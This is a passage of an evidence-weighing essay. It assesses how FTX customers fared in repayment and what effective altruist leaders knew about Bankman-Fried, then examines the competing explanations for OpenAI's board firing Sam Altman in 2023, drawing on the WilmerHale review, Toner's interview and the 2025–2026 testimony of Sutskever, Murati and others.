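- Bitcoin that the payment could buy: $20,111 ÷ $95,000 = 0.21

The customer received 119% of the claim, which was enough to buy back only 21% of the bitcoin, and was about $75,000 worse off than if FTX had kept the coin. A repayment rate r on a claim fixed at price P₀ buys r × P₀/P₁ coins at the later price P₁. At 119%, this customer came out behind once bitcoin rose above $20,111. A customer who had held dollars did much better, earning about 8% a year for the wait.

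Full repayment in dollars is poor evidence that nobody lost anything. Valuing all claims as of one date does have a reasonable purpose, since it lets a court divide the assets among people who held very different things. Customers would have benefited from this if bitcoin had fallen further, and some would have sold long before it reached $95,000.

The repayment of FTX's customers is also poor evidence that the company was solvent in 2022, because some of the money came from later gains. White writes that the Anthropic stake "proved lucrative after FTX's demise" and substantially helped to repay customers. The bankruptcy managers sold the stake, about 8% of Anthropic, in 2024 for about $1.3 billion, more than twice what Bankman-Fried had paid.

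FTX's bankruptcy estate would have made far more by waiting to sell its Anthropic shares. Later fundraising would have diluted the stake, but even 2% of Anthropic was worth about $25 billion at the end of its first day on the stock market in November 2026, roughly three times the missing $8 billion. Nobody knew this in November 2022, however, and FTX could not have met a run on its deposits with shares in a private start-up.

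### What effective altruist leaders knew

Critics who say that the movement's leaders "knew about" Bankman-Fried may mean that the leaders knew he was committing fraud, or that they knew he was dishonest and reckless. The evidence on the two claims differs greatly.

There is no good evidence that the leaders knew of the fraud. Effective Ventures hired the law firm Mintz to investigate its relationship with FTX. Mintz reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents, interviewed dozens of people, and found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures knew of the crimes. Halperin, a former federal prosecutor who led the investigation, added that Ellison, Wang and Singh had all testified that only they and Bankman-Fried knew (Halperin 2023).

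Effective Ventures paid for this review and published only its main finding, saying that a fuller account would expose confidential sources and give up legal protections. The review alone would be modest evidence that the recipients did not know of the fraud. The trial testimony makes the evidence much stronger, because three cooperating witnesses had strong reason to name anyone else who knew. The claim is *supported*.

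The evidence about Bankman-Fried's character goes back to April 2018, before FTX existed. Four Alameda executives, including his co-founder Tara Mac Aulay, called him into a conference room in Berkeley and offered to buy him out. In a planning document obtained by TIME, they accused him of "gross negligence", "misreporting numbers" and failing to tell investors about poor results, and warned that "Sam will lie, and distort the truth for his own gain". He sat in silence, left, and refused the next day. All four quit, along with about half of Alameda's 30 employees.

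Naia Bouscal, an engineer at Alameda, told TIME that they "didn't know how much money we actually had" and that Bankman-Fried treated the firm's own capital and its trading capital as one pool. Two people said he had registered himself as the firm's sole owner, although early executives believed he had agreed to hold 40%.

Mac Aulay and others then warned MacAskill, Beckstead and the philanthropist Holden Karnofsky, according to four people TIME did not name. The warnings reportedly covered dishonesty, the fight over ownership and inappropriate relationships with subordinates. In emails TIME reviewed, one senior figure wrote that MacAskill had dismissed such concerns as "rumor". MacAskill and Beckstead declined to answer detailed questions, citing the Mintz investigation, and Karnofsky did not respond.

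None of TIME's sources said they had warned of particular crimes or foreseen a fraud on this scale, and prosecutors say the fraud began in 2019. An employee who quit before FTX was founded likewise argues in *Some comments on the recent FTX TIME article* that people who had already left could have no first-hand knowledge of how FTX later dealt with Alameda.

#### MacAskill's account

MacAskill gave his account in April 2024. He said he had a blog post ready in March 2023, but Mintz strongly objected because his statements might influence other witnesses. He recalls the firm indicating that it might resign if he published. The review thus delayed the public account of one of the most important witnesses by about a year, and he had seen everyone else's account by the time he gave his own.

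In *Personal reflections on FTX*, MacAskill (2024) says he heard about the dispute only afterwards and took no view on who was right. People who had left told him that Bankman-Fried was reckless, uninterested in management, bad at handling conflict and too eager to double down. They also expected Alameda to fail. When Alameda and FTX instead became hugely successful and attracted prominent investors, he concluded that the critics had been wrong or that Bankman-Fried had matured.

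MacAskill's best evidence is that in 2022, people with old grievances against Bankman-Fried advised the Future Fund, took its grants or kept their savings on FTX. One of the most hostile people to have left Alameda wrote to him after the collapse that they had been as surprised as anyone. He checked part of his account with several people who had left Alameda or reduced their investment, and they told him it was accurate.

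A commenter objected that staying friendly with FTX proved little when it was giving away so much money. This is a fair point about the grants, but it applies less well to people who kept large parts of their own savings on the exchange, since anyone who suspected theft would have moved their money.

Another commenter noticed that TIME's sources say they warned MacAskill about lying and other unethical conduct, while everything on his own list concerns poor management. Both accounts could be sincere, since after five years a listener may remember a complaint about hidden losses as one about sloppy accounting. But the 2018 document shows that the executives' concerns did include dishonesty, so TIME's version of the warnings is more likely to be right. The notes or emails from MacAskill's conversations with Mac Aulay might settle what he heard.

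MacAskill certainly trusted Bankman-Fried later. In 2022 he offered to introduce him to Musk, who was then buying Twitter. When Musk asked whether he vouched for Bankman-Fried, MacAskill texted back, "Very much so!"

#### Two explanations of the misplaced trust

The evidence partly supports the claim that nobody could have known about the fraud. Professional investors with better access than any charity missed it, FTX had passed an audit, and one forecasting site put the risk to customers' money at about 1.3% a year. But several people in the movement had told its leaders that Bankman-Fried was dishonest.

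One commenter under MacAskill's post had thought the danger was higher. They first wrote that they had predicted a 10% yearly chance of a collapse that would spare customers. Then they checked their records from November 2021 and found that they had put a 10% chance on customers losing money through a hack or bad investments. By March 2022 they had cut it to 5%, and they never predicted fraud. Without the records, even this unusually careful forecaster would have misdescribed their own forecast, much as Fischhoff's subjects did after Nixon's trips.

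The claim that leaders ignored warnings is also partly supported. They received warnings and went on to accept Bankman-Fried's money and promote him, but they seem to have considered the warnings and then discounted them too heavily once he became rich. The matter came up at the time, as the title of Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried’s ethics in 2018* shows. One of TIME's sources described an internal inquiry at the Centre for Effective Altruism in 2019, the year he left its board. MacAskill gives more ordinary reasons for his departure, saying that Bankman-Fried was busy and the charity was reforming its board.

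### Whether the movement's ethics encouraged the risk

Some critics blame FTX's collapse on moral ideas that Bankman-Fried shared with his grantees. Many effective altruists are drawn to utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best overall consequences. Someone who believes this might take enormous risks or break ordinary rules if the expected benefit looked large enough. A year after FTX failed, people also blamed effective altruism for Altman's firing.

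A critic who replied to MacAskill argued that effective altruism had given FTX its people, money, reputation and ideology. The first two are well documented. MacAskill persuaded Bankman-Fried, then a student, to take a high-paying job and give the money away. TIME reports that Alameda's founders planned to donate half its profits, and that almost everyone who joined early was an effective altruist. The firm's starting money came from two donors in the movement. Luke Ding invested $6 million, and Jaan Tallinn lent it $110 million worth of the cryptocurrency ether.

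The same critic noted that effective altruists had committed more than 10% of the largest frauds in history while making up about a millionth of the world's population. But the 10% is a single case. If FTX is one of the ten largest frauds, any group Bankman-Fried belonged to accounts for at least a tenth of them.

The best evidence on ideology is Ellison's testimony that Bankman-Fried, as a utilitarian, did not think rules against lying and stealing could be justified, and that working for him made her more willing to do both. In a comment under *What should the EA community learn from the FTX SBF disaster*, Ryan Carey responds to MacAskill's view that most fraudsters do not think of what they are doing as fraud. He points out that Bankman-Fried's co-defendants said they knew it was wrong. If so, they needed some way to justify it to themselves, and their moral views could have provided one.

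There are also good reasons for doubt. Bankman-Fried spent customers' money on luxury property and celebrity endorsements, which are hard to explain as charity. A former Alameda employee who had clashed with him wrote in a comment on the fund's resignation statement that his flaws were not "at all a function of EA" and that he had always seemed more interested in power than in doing good. The employee added that people should put hardly any weight on this guess. MacAskill said that Bankman-Fried had betrayed the movement's principles, though he would have had reason to say so whether or not it was true.

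The claim that utilitarian ethics caused the fraud is untested, because we cannot tell what Bankman-Fried would have done with different beliefs. Ellison's testimony shows how he talked about rules but does not establish why he moved the money.

Trust within the movement probably mattered more to the grantees than moral theory did. According to Kerry Vaughan, who had friends at Alameda, nobody minded at first that Bankman-Fried had registered himself as its sole owner, "because everyone trusted each other as EAs". An early employee told TIME that Bankman-Fried's standing in the movement and his friendship with MacAskill made people who hoped to work in the movement later reluctant to speak out.

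### Ordinary checks on a donor

Effective Ventures had some checks on donors. By early 2021 the Centre for Effective Altruism had hired an outside company to research donors who gave more than $20,000 a year, and another to trace crypto donations. Checks of this kind can reveal a false identity or a criminal record, but Bankman-Fried had neither. People in the movement who had worked with him already had the most relevant information, but no one had the job of collecting it.

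The British charity had weaknesses in its own governance. The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, opened an inquiry into it in December 2022 and reported in May 2024. Two of the trustees had ties to the donor. One ran the FTX Foundation, and the other advised the Future Fund. The regulator found that it was sometimes unclear whether they were acting for the charity or for FTX. The charity gave trustees no training on conflicts of interest, and until October 2022 it did not ask new ones to disclose any. Its staff did not follow its financial procedures consistently, and it had no dedicated finance team until 2022.

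The regulator also found that the other trustees acted quickly and diligently once FTX failed. They set the FTX money aside and kept the two conflicted trustees out of decisions about it. The regulator found no evidence that either man had acted against the charity's interests. But its inquiry was about whether the trustees had met their legal duties, and it reached no conclusion on whether they should have taken Bankman-Fried's money.

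The explanation that grantees lacked ordinary checks is therefore *partly supported*. The gaps were real, and Effective Ventures said in 2023 that it had made its vetting of donors more rigorous. In *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures*, it also acknowledged mistakes that had harmed the community, but repeated that nobody there knew of the fraud. Even so, a charity with normal vetting would probably have accepted money from a donor backed by leading investors, despite a management dispute four years earlier.

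Better financial planning could have protected grantees even if no one had detected the fraud. The Future Fund could have asked Bankman-Fried to hand over several years of money before it made promises, and grantees could have waited for the cash before hiring. These steps would have prevented many of the broken promises, though not the demands for repayment. Effective Ventures drew a different lesson, about concentration, and decided in December 2023 to split up over the next year or two so that the Centre for Effective Altruism, 80,000 Hours and its other projects would each have their own board and staff.

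## The firing of Sam Altman in 2023: the explanations offered at the time

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board fired Altman. The directors offered one short reason and would not give examples. Within two weeks, at least six other explanations were circulating.

### A board of six

OpenAI's board began 2023 with nine members. Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman, resigned that year, and the others could not agree on replacements, according to New Atlas' *Accusations fly as time bomb ticks down at OpenAI*. Three of the six remaining directors worked at OpenAI: Altman, Brockman (the chair) and Sutskever. The three independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, director of strategy at a Georgetown University centre that studies technology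 and security.

OpenAI's bylaws, which dated from January 2016, let a majority of directors add or remove board members, as The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say* reports. The majority could act by written consent, without holding a formal meeting or warning the director concerned. Investors had no vote. Microsoft had invested more than $10 billion, but its chief executive heard about the firing only minutes before Altman did.

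The board had six directors, so firing Altman took four votes, and Sutskever and the three independent directors made exactly four. If three supporters of Altman had filled the vacant seats, a majority of the nine directors would have been five, and the same four would have been one vote short. Because the firing needed all four votes, a private motive of any one of these directors could have been a necessary cause, even if the other three voted for different reasons.

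According to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026), OpenAI has since changed its rules so that firing the chief executive takes the votes of two-thirds of the for-profit company's non-employee directors. That threshold would not have prevented Altman's firing in 2023, because all three non-employees on the board voted against him.

### Five days in November

- **Thursday 16 November:** The four directors vote to fire Altman, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. That evening Sutskever texts him to arrange a call.
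- **Friday 17 November:** At noon Sutskever tells Altman by video that he is out. The board makes Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. It removes Brockman as chair but expects him to stay in his job. He quits within hours, and three senior researchers follow.
- **Saturday 18 November:** Executives press the directors for their reasons, and talks begin about bringing Altman back.
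- **Sunday 19 November:** The talks fail. The board replaces Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch, and Altman accepts an offer from Microsoft.
- **Monday 20 November:** Sutskever says he "deeply regrets" his part in the firing, as Hetzner and Ivanova (2023) report, and signs a letter in which most of the staff threaten to leave.
- **Tuesday 21 November:** Late in the evening, already the 22nd on the US east coast, OpenAI announces that Altman will return. D'Angelo keeps his seat, beside two new directors: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary.

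OpenAI thus had three chief executives in a week: Altman, Murati for two days and Shear for three, before Altman took over again.

Brockman, the board's chair, did not know about the meeting at which his fellow directors fired Altman. Fortune (2023) pointed out that this was strange, because the chair usually decides when and where a board meets.

### "Not consistently candid"

In its official explanation that Friday, the board said a "deliberative review process" had found Altman "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (OpenAI, 2023). The board said this had hindered its ability to do its job and that it no longer had confidence in him. Because companies rarely accuse a departing chief executive so openly, many readers assumed that he had hidden something terrible. O'Brien (2023) reported for the Associated Press that OpenAI declined to say what he had allegedly hidden.

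The next morning, Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff in a memo that the board's decision was not a response to "malfeasance" or to how OpenAI handled its finances, business, safety, security or privacy. He called the firing "a breakdown in communication between Sam and the board". Axios printed the memo in full in *No "malfeasance" behind Sam Altman's firing, OpenAI memo says* (2023).

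Lightcap had spoken to the directors several times, but he was not one of them, and the firing had surprised him too. His phrase, a breakdown in communication, was also milder than the board's charge that Altman had lacked candour, because it allowed for blame on both sides. Staff who had stopped worrying about fraud now had to wonder why the board would fire a successful chief executive over a misunderstanding.

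Axios' *What OpenAI's board was thinking* (2023), published on 21 November, gave a fuller version from a person familiar with the board's thinking. According to this person, most of the directors had gradually come to feel that they could not trust what Altman told them, and they thought they could not oversee the development of powerful AI without that trust. There had been no single incident and no sudden leap in the technology. This account fits the official explanation well, but the source was anonymous and gave no examples either.

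#### The two examples

According to a Business Insider article of 20 November, Sutskever reportedly gave staff two examples of Altman's alleged conduct. Altman was said to have given the same project to two people, and to have told two board members different things about the same employee.

Neither example persuaded the employees. Both sounded like ordinary bad management, and managers sometimes assign overlapping work on purpose. Without names or dates, nobody could check whether Altman had lied or just changed his mind. By then many employees also regarded the firing as a coup and were unwilling to accept the board's reasons.

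The examples staff saw look less random now. Gizmodo reports that Sutskever, in sworn testimony two years later, described Altman telling him and another research leader "conflicting things about the way the company would be run". Amodei had complained of similar behaviour before he left. But two examples were too few to convince staff of a pattern, and they did not know that Sutskever had already compiled a long memo of examples for the independent directors.

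#### Why the board said so little

The directors had planned how to keep the firing secret, but not how to explain it. Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn’t over just yet* reported on 27 November that they hurried once they had a majority, because they expected Altman to fight back as soon as he found out. They did not foresee how the staff would react. At one meeting, Murati and other executives gave them 30 minutes to explain the firing or resign, and threatened to quit if they did neither, but the directors still gave no details.

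Musk suggested that "something scared" Sutskever, as Fortune's *Elon Musk warns ‘something scared’ OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever* (2023) reports. He also shared an anonymous letter, supposedly from former employees, that accused Altman and Brockman of "deceit and manipulation". The letter seemed to support the board's complaint, but it gave as few specifics as the board's own statement. Platformer's sources said the directors had never received it.

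### A dispute over safety

The leading theory in the first two days was that the board thought Altman was moving too fast. A person with direct knowledge told Bloomberg that Altman and the board had clashed over the pace of development, how to sell products and how to limit harm. Lichtenberg and Ivanova (2023) collected this and similar reports on 18 November in *Silicon Valley leaders are calling Sam Altman’s firing the biggest tech scandal*. Three people familiar with Sutskever's thinking told the New York Times that he increasingly worried about dangerous technology and felt Altman was not paying enough attention to the risk. The Atlantic described a power struggle between two camps that had drifted apart since the release of ChatGPT.

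This explanation made sense for a board whose legal duty was to humanity rather than to investors. But the best-sourced reports were about Sutskever, who had only one of the four votes. Axios' *The culture clash behind OpenAI's CEO firing* (2023) explained the other three with a guess that he "may have persuaded" the independent directors.

In a post at about 1 a.m. on 20 November, his first night as interim CEO, Shear (2023) wrote that he had checked the board's reasoning before accepting the job. "The board did *not* remove Sam over any specific disagreement on safety", he wrote, and its reasoning was "completely different from that". He also said that OpenAI had handled the firing very badly, and promised to hire an independent investigator within 30 days.

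Shear had not taken part in the decision and may not have known much about it. Bloomberg reported that he threatened to quit unless the board told him why it had fired Altman, and that he could not get its detailed reasons in writing. He may have received a general answer before he took the job and then failed to get the evidence behind it. He also wanted to reassure staff and customers, and told them he would not have taken the job without the board's support for selling OpenAI's models.

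Shear, however, took the dangers of AI seriously. A few months earlier he had put the chance of a catastrophe at between 5 and 50%, so he would probably have sympathized with a board that acted out of fear for safety, which makes his denial more credible. A source also told Semafor on 29 November that the technology's risks were not why the directors had acted, and that they were not worried about the pace of progress. A senior employee complained to Semafor that staff had repeatedly been told the dispute was not about safety, but had never been told what it was about.

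Shear's word "specific" leaves open the possibility that safety played a part in the firing. Lightcap and Shear ruled out a dispute over policy, but the directors could still have thought that Altman had misled them about safety. Their complaint would then have been about his honesty, though it would have mattered to them because of safety.

### Motives attributed to individual directors

Several other explanations were about what one or two directors stood to gain, or whom they disliked.

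#### Sutskever's quarrel with Altman

A New York Times article reprinted by Deccan Herald cited two people who said Sutskever objected to his shrinking role at OpenAI. In the weeks before the firing, Altman had promoted Jakub Pachocki, a researcher who had worked below Sutskever, to a position alongside him. Pachocki quit in protest the night Altman was fired.

The timing supports this explanation, and without Sutskever only three of the six directors would have voted to remove Altman. His resentment could have decided the vote without being the other directors' reason for acting. According to later reports, he presented the promotion to them as another example of Altman setting colleagues against each other, so this grievance overlaps with the complaint about candour. Altman played down any feud when he returned, writing in a message to staff, published by him and Taylor, that he had "zero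 ill will" towards Sutskever, but Sutskever lost his board seat.

#### D'Angelo's rival product

Some people also speculated early on that D'Angelo had acted for his company, Quora. On 26 October Quora had announced that people could build chatbots on its Poe service and earn money from them. On 6 November Altman presented GPTs, custom versions of ChatGPT that competed directly with Poe. D'Angelo had a conflict of interest, but nobody produced evidence that it influenced his vote. He stayed on the board after Altman's return, which would be surprising if Altman's team seriously believed he had acted for Quora. However, the team had at first demanded that every director resign, and letting D'Angelo stay was one of its concessions.

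#### A plot by effective altruists

Others explained the firing as a takeover by effective altruists. Toner had spent three years at Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder of AI safety work, which also gave grants to her research centre. McCauley sat on the British board of Effective Ventures, a charity that had taken money from FTX. After the firing, the board approached Anthropic about a merger. The New York Times reported that Toner had told employees that destroying OpenAI could be consistent with its mission.

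Toner and Altman had also clashed in October over a research paper she had co-written. Altman objected that it criticized OpenAI's approach to safety and praised Anthropic's, and people at OpenAI discussed whether she should leave the board. Two people familiar with those discussions later said Altman had falsely told one director that another wanted Toner removed. They described this as an example of why the directors distrusted him, not as the trigger for the firing.

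The theory's supporters could show that two directors had ties to the movement, but a majority needed four. In The New York Times's view, Sutskever increasingly shared the movement's fears about AI, but that did not make him a member, and D'Angelo had no comparable ties. The board approached Anthropic only after it had fired Altman and needed someone to run a company in revolt, so the approach is poor evidence of a plan made in advance.

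#### Altman's outside ventures

One early theory was that Altman was the one with a conflict of interest. Bloomberg reported that weekend that he had been seeking billions of dollars from Middle Eastern investors for a new company to make AI chips. He had also courted the chairman of the Japanese technology investor SoftBank about a consumer device. Sutskever and his allies reportedly thought he was exploiting OpenAI's name for these ventures.

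The fundraising was recent, and a director could reasonably have asked whom Altman was working for. Lightcap said the decision had nothing to do with financial or business practices, which counts against this explanation. But if directors felt that Altman had not told them enough about these plans, they could have considered that a lack of candour.

### The Q* letter

The most dramatic explanation came out on 22 November, after the deal for Altman's return. Two people told Reuters that several OpenAI researchers had written to the board before the firing to warn of a discovery that could threaten humanity. The discovery concerned a project called Q* (pronounced "Q-star"), whose model could solve some school-level maths problems when given vast computing power. Maths is difficult for language models because they predict likely words, and a maths problem usually has only one right answer. Some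 researchers hoped Q* would lead to AGI.

The Reuters article, republished by TechCentral, was more cautious than many retellings. Its sources described the letter as one item in a longer list of grievances, which included worries about selling new advances before understanding the consequences. Reuters had not seen the letter, the people said to have written it did not respond, and the sources did not specify what danger it described.

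Reuters' sources also disagreed with OpenAI about whether the company had confirmed the story. One source said the company had acknowledged both Q* and the letter in a message to staff. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Board Didn't Receive A Letter About Q* repeats a stronger claim, that Murati told staff the letter had led to the firing. OpenAI replied that she had only alerted staff to certain media stories, without commenting on their accuracy. This reply undercuts the stronger claim but leaves open whether a letter existed.

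Denials from the board's side followed quickly. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI board’s ouster of Sam Altman followed potential AGI breakthrough* (2023) reported on 23 November that a source had told The Verge the directors never received such a letter. Platformer and Semafor reported the same within a week. AllSides' *OpenAI Board Never Received Warning Letter About AI Breakthrough* (2023) reported that two people had told The Messenger it was not clear anyone had even written one. These four denials may not be independent, since all came from unnamed people and the outlets could have been talking to the same one or two.

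A week after his return, an interviewer asked Altman about Q*, and he called the matter "an unfortunate leak". BGR's *Did Sam Altman Just Confirm OpenAI's Q* AI Breakthrough?* took this as a sign that the concerns in the letter to the board were real, though he could have said the same about a leaked project that had prompted no letter. In the same interview, Murati said the firing had nothing to do with safety.

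The theory survived anyway, and when Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, people were still asking "What did Ilya see?", as Fortune (2024) recalled. That July, Reuters reported that OpenAI had continued the Q* project under the name Strawberry, and in September the company released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. The researchers who were excited about Q* had good reason to be. This makes the theory more tempting in hindsight, but it isn't evidence of what the directors had read in November 2023.

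Two of the four directors have since given their reasons. Toner said in a 2024 interview that Altman had withheld information and that the board learned about ChatGPT's release on Twitter (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). Sutskever gave his under oath in 2025. Both described a pattern of dishonesty and poor management rather than alarm about an algorithm.

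No document supporting the Reuters account has become public. The claim that a letter about Q* led to the firing is *contradicted*, because an on-the-record interview and sworn testimony from two of the people who made the decision outweigh two anonymous sources. The more modest claim that some researchers wrote down their worries about Q* and a director heard about those worries is *untested*.

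## The firing of Sam Altman: what documents and sworn testimony later showed

When they fired Altman, the directors gave the public no examples of the dishonesty they alleged. Most of the examples known today come from an interview Toner gave in 2024 and from Musk's lawsuit, in which Toner, McCauley, Murati, Sutskever and Altman all testified. A law firm had already reviewed the firing for OpenAI, but the company published only a summary.

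### The WilmerHale review

On 8 December 2023 a special committee of two new directors, Taylor and Summers, hired the law firm WilmerHale to find out what had happened. OpenAI announced the results three months later. The lawyers had read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including former directors, their advisers and OpenAI executives. They examined complaints about management and governance that had reached the old board, and others they came across themselves.

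WilmerHale concluded that trust between Altman and the board had broken down, and that the board's public statement had "accurately recounted the prior Board's decision and rationales". It found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or what the company had told investors, customers and partners. It also found that the directors had expected the firing to ease management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilize the company. They had acted hurriedly, without warning important partners, making a full inquiry, or giving Altman a chance to answer their concerns.

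The lawyers thus confirmed that the directors had given their real reason, but not that it was a good one. The summary gives no example of a misleading statement by Altman and does not establish whether he made any. Gerut (2024) noted in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* that the summary did not explain what caused the loss of trust.

WilmerHale also found that the board had acted within its "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". This does not settle whether the firing was wise, because a board with discretion may dismiss a chief executive it could also have kept. Gerut therefore went too far in taking the finding to mean that the board should not have fired him.

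The committee that paid for the review had an interest in its outcome. Taylor and Summers had joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back, and they used the review to recommend that the board endorse his return. Taylor announced that the board had unanimously concluded that Altman and Brockman were the right leaders. The board still included D'Angelo, who had voted to fire Altman. Sutskever, whom the lawyers interviewed, later testified that he knew of no reason to doubt Taylor's or Summers's independence. He also said he had been too far removed from the investigation to judge its integrity.

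The finding that the old directors had stated their reasons accurately was unfavourable to Altman, so it deserves more weight than a commissioned review's findings would normally get. The denial that safety or finances played a part suited a company that was selling AI models and raising money, so it needs support from other sources.

### Toner's account in 2024

Toner gave her first long interview about the firing in May 2024, on the podcast *The TED AI Show*. She said that for years Altman had withheld information, misrepresented what was happening at the company and in some cases lied outright to the board. In the passages Hetzner quotes, she said the board had put up with this because Altman always had an innocent-sounding explanation, and that all four directors concluded only after years of this that they "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us".

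If she is right, the board had no single shocking example to publish, which would help explain its silence in November 2023. But this also makes her account hard to test, because the directors were reinterpreting incidents whose explanations they had not challenged at the time. Her best-known example is that she learned of ChatGPT's release on Twitter. According to Robertson and Lopatto's (2026) live coverage of the trial, she repeated this under oath and added that she had not been surprised, because she "was used to the board not being very informed".

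ChatGPT came out almost a year before the firing, and the directors may have seen Altman's silence about it as part of a pattern only after they began to doubt him for other reasons. They could still have been right about the pattern. Toner was also making a political argument at the time. Days before the podcast came out, she and McCauley had written in The Economist that AI companies cannot be trusted to govern themselves, and dishonesty by Altman would support that claim.

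### Sutskever's 52-page memo

The most detailed evidence came from Sutskever, whom lawyers for Musk and OpenAI questioned on 1 October 2025. *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (Heath, 2026) reports that thousands of pages from the lawsuit became public in January 2026, including parts of the depositions of Altman, Brockman, Murati, Toner and McCauley.

Sutskever testified that he had talked to D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley about Altman before he wrote anything down. One of them, most likely D'Angelo, then asked whether he had screenshots, though Sutskever thought all three might have asked. He compiled a 52-page memo and sent it to them using a form of disappearing email because he was afraid it would leak. He did not send it to Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, he would "find a way to make them disappear". Sutskever thought the right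 response was to fire Altman.

The first page accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against each other. The later pages gave examples:

- Altman had lied to Murati about whether OpenAI's lawyers thought a new model needed a safety review.
- He had retaliated subtly against Murati after she criticized him.
- He had set Murati against Daniela Amodei, and had taken no firm position when Dario Amodei wanted to run all of research.
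- He had lied to Sutskever and undermined him in the episode involving Pachocki, the researcher he promoted.
- Y Combinator, the start-up incubator he once ran, had pushed him out for "similar behaviors".

Sutskever also wrote a memo criticizing Brockman. Sutskever's lawyers have a copy, but Musk's lawyers complained at the end of the deposition that they had never received one.

#### Where the evidence came from

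Sutskever told Musk's lawyer that most or all of the screenshots in the memo had come from Murati. His later answers to OpenAI's lawyer showed that several of the stories had also come from her. The claim about Y Combinator went from Lightcap, the chief operating officer, to Murati and then to Sutskever before the directors read it. Sutskever did not ask Lightcap about it, although they worked at the same company. Murati also told Sutskever that the payments company Stripe had "essentially fired" Brockman, and he did not ask Brockman about that either.

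Sutskever did not speak to Jason Kwon, the OpenAI lawyer whose opinion Altman had allegedly misreported, or to Diane Yoon, who, according to the memo, attended meetings between Altman and Murati. When OpenAI's lawyer asked why, he said it "didn't occur to me" and that he had fully believed Murati. The memo suggested that the directors talk to two senior colleagues, Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder. Sutskever did not know whether anyone had, and did not discuss it with the directors.

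Sutskever attributed the haste to the board being "inexperienced" in board matters. Secrecy must have played a part too, since the directors could hardly have interviewed half a dozen executives about Altman without him finding out, though they could have spoken to one or two. Sutskever said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this", and that secondhand knowledge should lead to further investigation. When OpenAI's lawyer asked whether he had learned any facts that changed his view, he said no.

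Some of the memo's examples would not prove dishonesty even if every detail were right. Sutskever thought Dario Amodei's demands were unfair and faulted Altman for not rejecting them outright. That is a complaint about indecision, and Altman has admitted to avoiding conflict. Sutskever's complaint about conflicting messages came from the Pachocki episode, which he witnessed directly. That may make it the best-sourced example in the memo, though it is also the one in which he had the most at stake.

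Sutskever's financial interests mostly gave him reason to go easy on Altman as a witness. Heath reports that Sutskever held about $4 billion in vested OpenAI shares when Altman was fired. In 2025 he still had a stake, which had grown in value, and he believed OpenAI was probably paying for his lawyers. But he now runs a competing laboratory, and he had his own decision to remove Altman to defend.

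### The testimony at the trial

The jury saw Murati's and Toner's depositions on video in the first week of May 2026. Toner said the process had started when Sutskever approached her with serious concerns. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) quotes her as saying there was "no one single cause". She said the directors had acted on a pattern of behaviour related to Altman's honesty, candour and resistance to board oversight.

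McCauley gave a similar reason. According to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, she was concerned that Altman had not been forthcoming enough for OpenAI's unusual structure to work. Her point applies to any nonprofit board that meets a few times a year and has no staff of its own, because such a board relies largely on the chief executive for information.

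Murati had worked with Altman every day. Asked whether he had been honest with her by the autumn of 2023, she paused for a long time and answered, "Not always." She agreed that he had undermined her and set executives against one another. The trial also brought out a memo she had written to him in September 2022, quoted in a Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. In it she complained of "constant panic" that created "chaos and churn", and of trying to do everything and do it fast. Because she wrote it at the time, the memo is good evidence that she had been dissatisfied for at least a year before the firing. But in the quoted passages she criticizes poor management and does not accuse Altman of lying.

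Sutskever testified in person on 11 May. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that he had spent about a year collecting evidence for the board. He had given a slightly different account in his deposition, saying that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year and had put the screenshots together when the independent directors asked for them. The difference matters because collecting evidence for a year would mean he had made up his mind early. Reuters also reports that he had discussed removing Altman with Murati "for a long time", so she was not just a bystander who had screenshots.

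Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, told the jury that eight witnesses, including Musk, had said Altman misled or lied to others. The evidence is weaker than that number makes it sound, because Murati supplied the material for Sutskever's memo, which helped persuade the directors. Much of what these people believed in November 2023 therefore came from her.

Some of the evidence is independent of Murati. Toner knew firsthand what the board had not heard, and McCauley knew whether Altman had described her views correctly. Dario Amodei was keeping notes on Altman's alleged deceptions before 2021, when Murati had a less senior job and the independent directors had no quarrel with Altman. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI official, testified in Altman's favour, saying that Altman had been honest with him in all their direct dealings. This does not contradict Murati's account, since Altman could well have been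 honest with Achiam and dishonest with her.

### Did GPT-4 Turbo need a safety review?

One allegation in the memo concerns safety, and Murati testified about it directly. GPT-4 Turbo was a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4 that Altman presented in November 2023. OpenAI's internal deployment safety board reviewed new models before their release.

Murati testified that Altman told her OpenAI's legal department had decided that the model did not have to go through the safety board. She then asked Kwon, and testified that what he was saying and what Altman was saying "were not the same thing" (quoted in Shopifreaks, *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath*, 2026). *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports that when a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no". According to AI Directory, Murati had the safety board review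 the model anyway.

Murati's testimony is good evidence that the two men's accounts differed, but it does not show why. Altman may have invented the legal advice to save time, he may have taken a casual remark from Kwon as clearance, or Kwon may have told Altman one thing and Murati another. Murati was in a better position than most to guess which was true, but she had not heard what Kwon said to Altman.

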